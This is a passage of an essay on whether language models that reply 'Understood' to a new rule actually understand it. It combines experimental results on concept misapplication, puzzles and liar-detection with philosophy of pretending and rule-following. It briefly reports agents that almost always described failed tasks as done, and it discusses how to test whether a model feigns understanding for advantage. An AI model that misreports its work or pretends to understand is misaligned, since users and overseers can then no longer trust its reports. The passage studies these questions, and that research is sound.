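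GPT-4o contradicted itself on 32 per cent of its examples and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 31 per cent, before the researchers again doubled the rates. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, did so on only about 2 per cent, and the average across models was 11 per cent. The researchers conclude that models' failures reflect conflicting ideas of a concept as well as mistaken ones. Conflicting ideas would explain GPT-4o's failures much better than DeepSeek-R1's. DeepSeek-R1 almost always agreed with its own examples but got 39 per cent of the generation tasks wrong, more likely because of a consistent misconception or the extra conditions.

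A second automatic test started from questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. When a model answered one correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them and then grade the answers. In one case, Claude correctly said that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question in which one person's father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers.

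Those brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers. The brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both people, so the two are third cousins. Claude gave that correct answer, then mistakenly marked it wrong.

Models also graded answers in which they had deliberately planted a subtle error. On average, 31 per cent of their grades differed from the expected ones. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, since a model that contradicts itself must be wrong at least once, and two matching mistakes would go unnoticed. But a model could also miss the planted error through carelessness, or fail to plant one, in which case a correct grade would count against it. The model o3-mini contradicted fewer than 2 per cent of its own examples but gave unexpected grades 33 per cent of the time, which suggests that the two tests measure different things.

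### The same design with newer models

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the design to puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning, and tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid.

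The models also had to write the rule as a computer program, judge whether five pairs followed it, create a new pair, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a second grid to a possible first. On 400 public puzzles, the three models named above produced the right grid 84 to 89 per cent of the time, but they passed all five of these other tests on only 38 to 58 per cent of the puzzles. On 50 newly written puzzles, no model passed all five more than 8 per cent of the time.

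Requiring a model to pass all five tests lowers its score even if it is equally good at each of them, as with CL-bench's all-or-nothing scoring. To see whether the variety of the tests mattered, Beger and colleagues took 20 puzzles on which GPT-5.4 had passed all five tests, and compared running each test once with running one test five times. At least one failure occurred in 25.5 per cent of trials with varied tests and 20.2 per cent of trials with repeated ones. Without the test that requires creating a new pair, the figures were 15.0 and 14.4 per cent. So most failures on these puzzles look like ordinary unreliability, with little sign of a special difficulty in moving from one use of a rule to another.

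The researchers also looked at cases where a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another test. Of those wrong answers, 21.1 per cent agreed with the program. Most of these mistakes therefore didn't come from consistently applying a wrong rule that the model had written down. The figure isn't a success rate, because it leaves out correct answers, and a wrong answer would be expected to conflict with a correct program.

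In every test, however, the model saw only the example grids in a fresh context, so it had to infer the rule again and may have inferred a different one. The original experiment had a similar limitation, since the model had to judge whether a text was an instance of a named concept without being given the definition. Including the model's own program or definition in the later prompts would test whether it can apply a rule it has stated.

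### The knowing-doing gap

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) examines the *knowing-doing gap* in decision-making, a model's failure to act effectively on knowledge it has. The tasks included tic-tac-toe and *bandit* problems, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs. A good player has to try unfamiliar options as well as return to the best one so far. The models tended to be greedy, sticking with what had looked best, even after stating the correct rationale. Reinforcement learning on the models' own written reasoning narrowed the gap.

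*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) reports a larger gap in a game where the player chooses between options and a source reports whether each choice earned a point. The reports are accurate for the first four rounds. Then the payoffs of the original options may swap, and the source may start reporting the opposite of every result. The prompt then gives the true result of one later round. If it differs from the source's report, the source is lying and will continue to lie.

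Suppose such a source reports that a new option, C, paid a point and another, D, paid nothing. Exactly one of them pays, so it must be D. For each history, Nik Khah asked in separate prompts whether the source was honest and which new option paid. The models had to reply with a single letter, without written reasoning.

In histories where two Qwen2.5 models had correctly said that the source was lying, they chose the rewarded option only 12 to 20 per cent of the time and otherwise followed the source. Llama 3.1 70B chose the rewarded option 37 to 44 per cent of the time, so it also followed the source more often than not.

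The correct verdicts are weaker evidence of knowledge than they seem, because the models readily labelled sources as liars. The larger Qwen model identified every liar, but it also called an honest source a liar in 58 per cent of the histories where the payoffs had swapped. Those histories are identical, except for the true result, to ones in which a source lied and the payoffs did not change. If the two kinds of history were equally common, the model's verdict of "lying" would be right only 63 per cent of the time (1/1.58).

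In Nik Khah's control, the prompt stated whether the source had started lying, and the models answered the question about the new options correctly about 99 per cent of the time. They could evidently reverse a liar's report. But when the question didn't ask whether the source was lying, and the models had no room to reason in writing, they usually failed to work out that it was.

### Why separate prompts are weaker evidence

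A model answers each prompt from the text of that prompt. Nik Khah's second prompt contained the evidence against the source, but not the verdict the model had given in response to the first prompt. If the model followed the source in its second answer, it may not have been disregarding its own conclusion, because it may never have reached one while answering that prompt.

Ordinary errors also produce mismatches between separate answers. Suppose a model defines 90 per cent of concepts correctly and applies 90 per cent correctly, with random errors. It will define a concept correctly and then misapply it in 9 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.1), even though it is no worse at applying concepts than at defining them. Differences in wording or difficulty between the two questions can also cause mismatches.

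A contradiction within one answer is harder to explain in these ways, because the correct conclusion is already in the context when the model acts. This happens in the atomic chess traces where the model rejects a move and then submits it. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which models notice that a problem can't be solved but still report a solution. Even in these cases, the written conclusion may not have determined the model's action, but the model can't have failed simply because nobody asked the right question.

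Testers who use two prompts can get some of the same benefit by copying the model's first answer into the second prompt. In Nik Khah's game, the second prompt could include the model's own conclusion that the source was lying and then ask about C and D. The control with the printed answer was similar, and it nearly eliminated the error.

### Applying a rule without being able to state it

Models can also follow a rule that they can't put into words. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) trained GPT-3 to label short strings of words according to simple rules, such as whether the string contained the word "lizard". They included strings with changes such as misspellings or different capitalisation to check that the model hadn't learned some cruder pattern.

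After training, GPT-3 classified over 90 per cent of strings correctly for each of ten rules, but it didn't state any of the rules correctly in 200 attempts. After further training on correct explanations of other rules, it still never stated seven of the ten correctly, and it exceeded 15 per cent accuracy on only one. It did somewhat better when it could choose between two explanations, so part of the problem may have been composing an answer.

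GPT-4 worked out the rules from examples in its context. For the three rules it classified by most accurately, it stated the rule correctly 72 per cent of the time. Most of this work dates from before June 2023, so it is of historical interest as a measure of ability. It still shows that a model can apply a rule without explaining it correctly, and can also do the reverse, since the model Saka trained on the text of a rule could recite it but not apply it. A test of one ability is therefore an unreliable test of the other.

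### What "Understood" predicts

If a model replies "Understood" to a new rule, that is evidence that it will follow the rule only when the model gives this reply more often before complying than before failing to comply. Suppose a model follows new rules in 60 per cent of conversations. If it always replies "Understood", the chance that it will comply after that reply is still 60 per cent. If it replies "Understood" in 95 per cent of the conversations where it complies and 80 per cent of those where it doesn't, the chance rises only to 64 per cent.

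In the experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues, models correctly defined nearly every concept, so a correct definition did little to distinguish the concepts they would apply well from those they wouldn't. A model's explicit prediction of its own behaviour is more informative than a polite acknowledgement, but in Camassa and Shiller's experiment such predictions were only modestly better than always predicting failure. Statements made after a task can be no better, as when Xu and colleagues' agents almost always reported failed tasks as done.

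A reply that restates the rule is better evidence of understanding than "Understood", because it can reveal a misreading. A reply that works through a case where the old and new rules give different answers is better still. If the user has announced left-to-right calculation, a model that answers "so 2 + 3 × 4 is now 20" can't have mistaken the announcement for a reminder of the usual order of operations. The worked case may also help the model later, because it leaves an example of the new rule in the context.

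Researchers could test whether a model's acknowledgement predicts that it will apply a new rule. They would announce many rule changes, record the model's replies, and then test it on cases where the old and new rules require different answers. To test whether the reply also affects what the model does, they could write the reply themselves, using "Understood" in some conversations, a restatement of the rule in others and a worked case in the rest. Some of the notices should be impossible to follow, for example because they refer to a missing attachment. If the model replies "Understood" to those as well, the reply is probably just a polite convention.

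## Whether pretending to understand a rule differs from understanding it

A model that answers "Understood" when the new rule was in a missing attachment has written something false, but it may not have been pretending. A tourist who nods at directions he can't follow is pretending, because he wants the other person to think he has followed them, while a toddler who says "yes" to every question probably isn't. Whether a model is more like the tourist or the toddler depends on what pretending is. Whether a good enough pretence of understanding a rule could amount to understanding it also depends on what understanding a rule is.

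### What pretending requires

Two Oxford philosophers published an exchange on pretending in 1958. In the basic case Austin describes in *Pretending*, someone performs in front of others to give them a false impression of himself and hide what is really going on. His examples include a window-cleaner who does a thorough job while noting the valuables inside the house. The man is pretending to be cleaning the windows, even though he really is cleaning them, because the cleaning is a cover.

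Anscombe, in a reply reprinted in *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*, denies that the pretender has to be present, since one can pretend to be angry in a letter. This matters for models because they communicate mostly in text. Her general account of pretending is "trying to appear what you are not". The words "what you are not" describe the appearance the pretender is after, and they don't have to be true. A man can pretend to have swallowed poison when, without knowing it, he has. Similarly, a student who thinks she hasn't grasped a rule may bluff her way through an exam, get every answer right, and turn out to have understood the rule.

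Anscombe holds that real pretence requires a purpose and the idea of getting something by *seeming* a certain way. A six-month-old baby who cries to be picked up has a purpose, but there is no reason to think it has any idea beyond that crying works. A dog that was once lame and now limps for attention, until it sees a rabbit, is a borderline case. Anscombe says we may call this pretending or not, as long as we are clear about the facts. Wittgenstein had asked why a dog can't simulate pain. Bayne (2003) points out in *Anscombe vs. J. L. Austin on Pretending* that Wittgenstein's answer was that the dog's behaviour lacks the surroundings that would make it a simulation.

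With these conditions, one can separate four situations in which someone says "Understood" to the left-to-right rule and then answers 14 to 2 + 3 × 4:

| | Believes they understand? | Aims to seem to understand? | Other conflict cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding with a slip | yes | no | mostly right |
| Sincere misunderstanding | yes | no | follow some other rule |
| Pretended understanding | no | yes | guessed, copied or avoided |
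| Words with no belief behind them | no belief either way | no | could go either way |

The boundaries of pretending are not sharp. Anscombe describes a schoolmaster who has beaten a boy for writing an insult about a teacher, then assures the boy's parent that such behaviour is not at all normal. He isn't telling a plain lie, because he would need a moment's reflection to realise that he knows better. Someone who says "understood" in a meeting while only half listening may be in a similar position.

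Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *Potemkin understanding* for cases where a model defines a concept correctly but applies it wrongly. They define it only by this pattern of answers, which a sincere misunderstanding could also produce, even though the name suggests pretence.

Anscombe also says an observer can detect even a flawless performance of anger by asking what the person is angry about, whether they really mind it, and what they are trying to achieve. With a brief pain, there may be nothing to examine beyond the behaviour itself. Understanding a rule is more like anger, since an observer can set another problem or find out what the person stands to gain by seeming to understand. Bayne objects that Anscombe explains how to detect pretence but not what makes it true that someone is pretending. This objection matters most when the pretender never makes a mistake, because the observer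 then has little evidence to use.

### Understanding as an ability

Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguishes knowing *how* to do something from knowing *that* something is the case. A person who makes legal chess moves and protests at illegal ones knows how to play, even if they have forgotten how to state the rules. Being able to recite the rules isn't enough. Ryle argues that consulting a rule can't be what makes an action intelligent, because one can also consult rules well or badly, for example by picking the wrong one. If consulting a rule well meant consulting another rule first, the consulting would never end.

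By this standard, Saka's model, which could recite a rule but not apply it, did not understand it. GPT-3 came closer in the experiment by Sherburn and colleagues, where it applied rules that it couldn't state. But for Ryle, correct answers alone don't show understanding. He contrasts a drilled habit, in which each performance copies the last, with a trained skill that adjusts to new circumstances. A model skilled at calculating from left to right should be able to evaluate an expression in a table or one with ten operators, and detect when a user misapplies the rule.

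In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein asks how a rule can determine what to do in a new case. In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to continue number series, and the pupil obeys the order "+2" correctly up to 1,000. Beyond that, he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. He apparently took the order to mean "add 2 up to 1,000, 4 up to 2,000, 6 up to 3,000, and so on".

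The teacher can explain what "+2" means, but the pupil can also take the explanation in an unexpected way, because no statement of a rule determines by itself how to apply it. Similarly, a user who tells a model to calculate from left to right "even when multiplication comes later" has ruled out one misreading and left others.

Wittgenstein still distinguishes correct applications of a rule from incorrect ones. He says that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that we show this grasp in what we call following the rule or going against it in actual cases. For him, following a rule is a practice, and thinking that you are following it is not the same as following it. So even a person can sincerely say "Understood" without understanding the rule.

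Wittgenstein also describes a man who wants to convince someone that he can read Cyrillic. The man memorizes a Russian sentence and recites it while looking at the page. He knows that he isn't reading, and he has some sense of this as he speaks. That feeling doesn't seem to be what distinguishes him from a reader, because Wittgenstein then imagines a fluent reader who, perhaps because of a drug, reads an unfamiliar text aloud correctly while feeling that he is reciting from memory. It would be odd to deny that this second man was reading. He resembles the student who understands the rule but thinks she is bluffing.

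### Plus and quus

Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), turned these remarks into a sceptical argument. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. They now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic asks how they know that by "plus" they have always meant addition, and not a function called *quus*:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

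| Numbers | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 12 | 12 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

Everything the person has ever calculated fits both functions. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125, but asks what fact about the person makes it true that they meant addition before. Recalling a method, such as counting out two heaps and then counting them together, doesn't help, because the sceptic can give "count" a similarly deviant meaning.

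Testers of language models face a practical version of this problem. If a model gives the left-to-right answer to a hundred expressions with up to four operators, it may calculate from left to right in general, or it may return to the ordinary order when there are more than four. Testing expressions with five operators, and then six, rules out some alternatives, and knowledge of the model's internal workings might rule out more. Kripke's sceptic would still object that any finite record fits more than one rule.

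One reply is that the missing fact is a *disposition*, a tendency to respond in a certain way. Even before anyone asked about 68 and 57, the person would have answered 125, not 5, if asked. Kripke raises three objections to this reply.

1. Dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so nobody is disposed to give their sum. A person's actual dispositions therefore fit addition and also countless functions that differ from it only for such numbers.
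2. People are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry means addition and does it badly. If dispositions settled the meaning, that person would be perfectly calculating some other function.
3. What I meant by "plus" determines what I *should* answer, whereas a disposition determines only what I *will* answer.

Defenders of the reply can appeal to how people would answer if they had unlimited memory and made no errors. Kripke objects that nobody knows what a person with a vastly enlarged brain would do. And if "no errors" means "answers in accordance with addition", defenders are assuming what they needed to explain.

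The second answer is easy to illustrate with a language model, because researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times. Suppose a model is told to calculate from left to right, and it answers 20 to 2 + 3 × 4 in 91 per cent of fresh conversations and 14 in the rest. It may be following the rule with occasional slips, or it may have adopted neither this rule nor the usual order of operations and be choosing between two answers. Researchers can't tell which from the frequencies, but the user who stated the rule can still know that 14 is wrong.

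The sceptic's question is as hard to answer for a person as for a model, so Kripke's argument doesn't show that models only pretend to follow rules while people really follow them. Kripke's own solution appeals to the community, whose members say that someone means addition when that person's answers agree with theirs often enough for them to rely on it, as a customer relies on a shopkeeper to add up a bill. A pretender whose answers always agreed would also pass this test.

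### A pretender who is never wrong

If a pretender gave the right answer in every case, including new ones, it is hard to say what would be missing. The argument that nothing would be missing runs as follows:

1. To understand a rule is to be able to apply it correctly, in new cases as well as familiar ones.
2. A perfect pretender can apply it correctly in every case.
3. Therefore, a perfect pretender understands the rule.

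The conclusion is less paradoxical than it sounds, because someone can pretend to understand a rule while actually understanding it. Pretence and reality coexist in the same way in Anscombe's example of the poisoned man. The pretender would be mistaken in thinking that he didn't understand the rule.

According to the second premise, the pretender *can* apply the rule. Whether he can depends on how he gets his answers. Austin noticed that some things are hard to pretend to do without actually doing them. A man might pretend to be playing golf by playing a few strokes, but Austin asks whether he could continue all round the course without actually playing golf. Pretending to hole a putt in front of a crowd may be impossible, because any convincing pretence would put the ball in the hole. By contrast, someone who makes three random chess moves and resigns has moved the pieces legally but, in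 Austin's view, wasn't playing chess, perhaps because playing requires trying to win.

Calculating seems closer to holing a putt. Suppose a pupil adds 2 and 3 to get 5, multiplies by 4 and writes 20. If each step depends on the numbers in the right way, he has calculated, even if his only aim was to look busy. To pretend without calculating, he has to get the answers from somewhere else. If he chooses at random between the left-to-right answer and the ordinary one, his chance of getting twenty conflict cases right is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. He could copy from a neighbour, listen to an earpiece or memorise an answer sheet, but then somebody else has done the calculating, either at the time or beforehand.

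So the pupil can perfectly pretend to calculate without calculating himself, but only if he has access to the results of someone else's calculation. The argument is therefore ambiguous about what "can" means. The pupil with the earpiece can give the right answers, but he can't work them out. If understanding requires being able to work them out, he doesn't understand, and the second premise is false of him. The argument works only for pretenders who work out the answers themselves.

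### The lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a machine that relies entirely on its programmers' work. He first concedes that it is hard to see how an unintelligent system could perfectly pretend to be intelligent. He then considers every conversation that a person could type in an hour. The number is enormous but finite, because there are only so many strings of letters. A large team of programmers records the conversations in which one side's replies are all sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

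The user types a sentence, A, and the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the user types C, the machine finds a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints the fourth sentence. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject.

This machine would also pass tests of rule changes. In some of the recorded conversations, the user announces left-to-right calculation, the other side replies "Understood", and the answer given for 2 + 3 × 4 is then 20. In others, there is no announcement and the answer is 14. The machine can't work out either answer, but no test of an hour or less would reveal this.

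Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it. He supports this with a more ordinary example. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once, taking black against one and white against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves in his game with the other. His moves are excellent, but they are no evidence that he is intelligent. Block doesn't require the process to be human-like. He says Martians with very different minds could be intelligent too, provided that they didn't merely repeat someone else's replies.

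In one objection to this conclusion, Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. The dispute then depends partly on what counts as behaviour. If an observer may consider where the words came from, much of what Block calls process counts as behaviour.

Dennett argues in *Can Machines Think?* (1985) that nobody could build a machine that stores a reply for every possible conversation, because the number of conversations grows too quickly with their length. A searching conversation is therefore still good evidence of intelligence. The same reasoning applies to arithmetic. An expression with twenty numbers from 1 to 9 and nineteen operators, each +, −, × or ÷, can take 9²⁰ × 4¹⁹ forms, or about 3 × 10³⁰. Models learn from trillions of pieces of text, around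 10¹² or 10¹³, so a model that reliably solved new expressions of this length could not have stored all the answers. It might have stored small results such as 5 × 4 = 20 and combined them, but people also calculate that way.

*Functionalists* hold that a mental state consists in its causal role, which is how it connects inputs, other mental states and actions. They can accept much of what Block says about his machine, because they care about internal organisation as well as answers. In a person who understands the left-to-right rule, the same grasp of the rule helps to produce an answer, a correction and an explanation, whereas Block's machine has only separate recordings of each. On this view, a pretender whose internal states were connected in the right way would understand the rule, whatever those states were made of.

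### The Chinese Room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, argues against the functionalist position. He knows no Chinese, and he imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and English rules for matching one set of symbols with another by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for *intentionality*, the property of being about something. He thinks brains have it because of their causal features.

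The thought experiment assumes that Searle understands the English rules and applies them perfectly, but he doesn't understand what the Chinese symbols are about. Suppose one of the Chinese messages says to calculate from left to right, and the next contains 2 + 3 × 4 written in Chinese characters. By following the rules, he produces the Chinese for 20. Someone or something has calculated, although he doesn't know that the exchange was about arithmetic. So even if a perfect pretence of calculating always involves real calculation, it doesn't follow that a perfect pretence of understanding involves real understanding.

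The best-known objection is that the man is only part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle replies that he could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But this assumes that he would share any understanding that occurred in his head. He couldn't explain in English what he had just said in Chinese, yet he would give the right answer if someone asked him in Chinese. This is at least an unusual division of abilities within one person, and his sincere denial in English that he understands doesn't settle how to describe his ability to answer in Chinese.

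Dennett, commenting on the article when it appeared, called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a story that leads people to a conclusion by directing their attention to some features and away from others. The story obscures the scale of the computation. A model with 70 billion weights performs roughly 140 billion arithmetic operations for each piece of text it generates, which would take a person working by hand over 4,000 years at one operation per second. This slowness makes it harder to trust a guess about whether such a process would amount to understanding, though it doesn't refute Searle.

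In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett argues that a system has beliefs if attributing beliefs and aims to it reliably predicts a wide range of its behaviour. On this view, it makes sense to call someone a pretender only if we would then expect them to act differently from someone who understands, for example by avoiding hard questions or dropping the act when nobody is watching. If they kept up the pretence in every circumstance, calling them a pretender would not change what we expect them to do.

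A pocket calculator that works from left to right never breaks that rule, but few people would say that it understands it. Searle mentions that people say an adding machine "knows how" to add, but he takes this to be a figure of speech. Ryle and Dennett could agree that the calculator lacks understanding, but on their account this is because it lacks further abilities. It can't explain the rule, apply it to a word problem, spot a user's error or switch to another rule on request. Searle's room has all of those abilities in Chinese, and he says that understanding is still missing. He and they disagree about whether abilities are ever enough for understanding, and more test results wouldn't settle that.

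### A model that says "Understood" and fails

These arguments about perfect pretenders don't explain why a model says "Understood" and then answers 14. If Searle is right, running a program isn't enough for understanding, whether the program answers 14 or 20. Since that is the same in both cases, it can't explain why some models succeed where others fail, or why one model can follow a rule in one position and neglect it in another.

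Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role play with large language models*, suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character. In their example, a chatbot playing twenty questions says it has thought of an object, answers yes or no to each question, and finally names the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its previous answers. It apparently never had one particular object in mind, and said it did because that is what a player in the game would say.

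"Understood" could be a line of the same kind, since a helpful assistant says it after an instruction. On this reading, the model isn't pretending. Austin distinguishes acting and rehearsing from pretending, and Anscombe sets aside mock performances for the same reason. The character is sincere, and a model playing it need not have any aim of its own. But a model playing a competent assistant also has to produce the sum, whereas an actor can play a surgeon without operating.

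Researchers could adapt the twenty-questions example to test this reading. They would give a model an ambiguous notice, such as "from now on, work from the left", and let it reply "Understood". They would then ask what it had taken the notice to mean, and generate many answers from that same point in the conversation. If the answers split evenly on whether multiplication still came first, the "Understood" would not have expressed either interpretation.

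### Whether the reply asserts anything

On a more radical view, a model's "Understood" is neither true nor false, because the model hasn't asserted anything. To assert something is to vouch that you believe it. G. E. Moore noticed a sign of this in 1942: the sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, since people are often unaware of the weather, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. Someone can read the same words aloud from a worksheet without absurdity, because readers don't vouch for what they read.

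In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognise this. They gave eleven open models and Claude Haiku 5.5, each with and without reasoning, 200 statements such as "The side gate is closed". A character called Robin sincerely added "but I don't believe that", and the model judged whether her remark made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than coherent ones ("but that's okay") and more often than contradictions ("but it isn't"), as people do.

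The researchers then had Robin read the first half from a worksheet and add a comment of her own. Acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points with reasoning and 40 without. In a control, Robin said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which wasn't on the worksheet. Acceptance of this fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. So the models' judgements depended on whether Robin was vouching for the words, not just on their form.

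In a second test, the models played speaker and listener in separate prompts. As speakers, they rated what Robin would say in each of twelve situations. As listeners, they rated which situations she might be in, given what she said. In one situation, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but believes that it isn't. As speakers, most models ruled out her saying "It's safe, but I don't believe that it is". As listeners, many of the same models took that sentence to come from someone in her position. With reasoning, such mismatches affected 27 to 58 per cent of the situations that the speakers had ruled out, depending on the model family, compared with 2 to 34 per cent without reasoning. The Qwen models and Haiku named Moore in over 89 per cent of their reasoning traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as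 a requirement on speakers.

The mismatch may be partly an artefact, because the researchers reduced each rating to "possible" or "not possible". A listener also has to consider how common each situation is. As an invented example, suppose that Robin reads aloud in 1 per cent of conversations and says the odd sentence in half of those, while she doubts good evidence in 10 per cent and says it in 3 per cent of those. She then says it while reading aloud in 0.5 per cent of all conversations and while doubting in 0.3 per cent. A sensible listener who heard the sentence would take both explanations seriously, even though a doubter is very unlikely to say it. A model that gave these ratings and took both explanations seriously would be consistent, but counting 3 per cent as "not possible" would make it look inconsistent.

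Either way, the study concerns Robin's assertions, not the models' own. A model could know what an assertion requires of Robin and still write "Understood" without believing it. Conversely, a small child can assert that it is raining without being able to judge Moore's sentence. Philosophers still debate whether models assert anything. Gubelmann argued in 2024 that models cannot yet perform speech acts, while Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne compare them to children learning to talk and propose an intermediate category of "proto-assertion".

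A first-person test would bear on this more directly. After each of many notices, researchers could ask the model for an acknowledgement in one conversation and, in another, for the probability that it will apply the rule correctly. If it wrote "Understood" as often when its estimate was 30 per cent as when it was 90 per cent, it would not be using the word to express that estimate. Researchers could also ask for both in one reply. "Understood, but I probably haven't understood it" would be close to Moore's sentence, and a model that wrote such things without pointing out anything odd would not be vouching for the truth of "Understood". In Camassa and Shiller's experiment, some models predicted their own replies much better than others, which suggests that the results would differ between models.

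### Understanding in part

The remaining possibility is that the model understands the rule to some extent. This fits Ryle's account, since skills come in degrees. He observes that a person can be half-trained but can't be half-informed of a single fact. A model might apply left-to-right calculation correctly to short expressions in the chat but not to long ones or to figures in a table. There would then be no simple yes or no answer to whether it really understands the rule, just as there isn't one to whether someone with holiday French really speaks French.

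This view risks fitting any result, since every score between 0 and 100 per cent can count as a degree of understanding. To make it testable, its proponents have to specify which cases the model can handle and predict the results of new tests. Random errors at the same rate in every kind of case would look more like slips. Most of GPT-5.4's failures on the grid puzzles that Beger and colleagues retested fit that pattern. By contrast, QwQ 32B's failures had a definite boundary, since they occurred mainly where Thimmaiah and colleagues had swapped the meanings of familiar symbols.

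The readings make different predictions, although more than one of them may be true of the same model:

| Reading | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Slip | Scattered errors, which the model corrects when it sees its own answer |
| Misunderstanding | Errors that all fit one other rule, which the model also gives when asked what the notice means |
| Pretence | "Understood" becomes more common when the claim brings an advantage and rarer when a check will follow, with no change in ability |
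| Role play | Acknowledgements change with the character in the prompt, and restatements vary when generated again |
| No assertion | The reply is unrelated to the model's own estimate of its chances |
| Partial understanding | Success in some kinds of case and failure in others, in a pattern that predicts new results |

Pretence needs the most specific evidence, because Anscombe's two conditions require both a purpose and the idea of gaining by seeming. False reports of success aren't enough, since Xu and colleagues' agents may have made them without noticing the failure, even where the service had returned a record of it. To look for a purpose, researchers could tell a model in some conversations that admitting confusion will get it a clearer version of the rule, and in others that it will lose the task to another model. They would also vary whether the model expects a test. If the model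 claimed to understand more often when the claim kept it in the task and no test would follow, and its reasoning mentioned how the reply would look to the user, researchers would have grounds for ascribing both the purpose and the idea to it.
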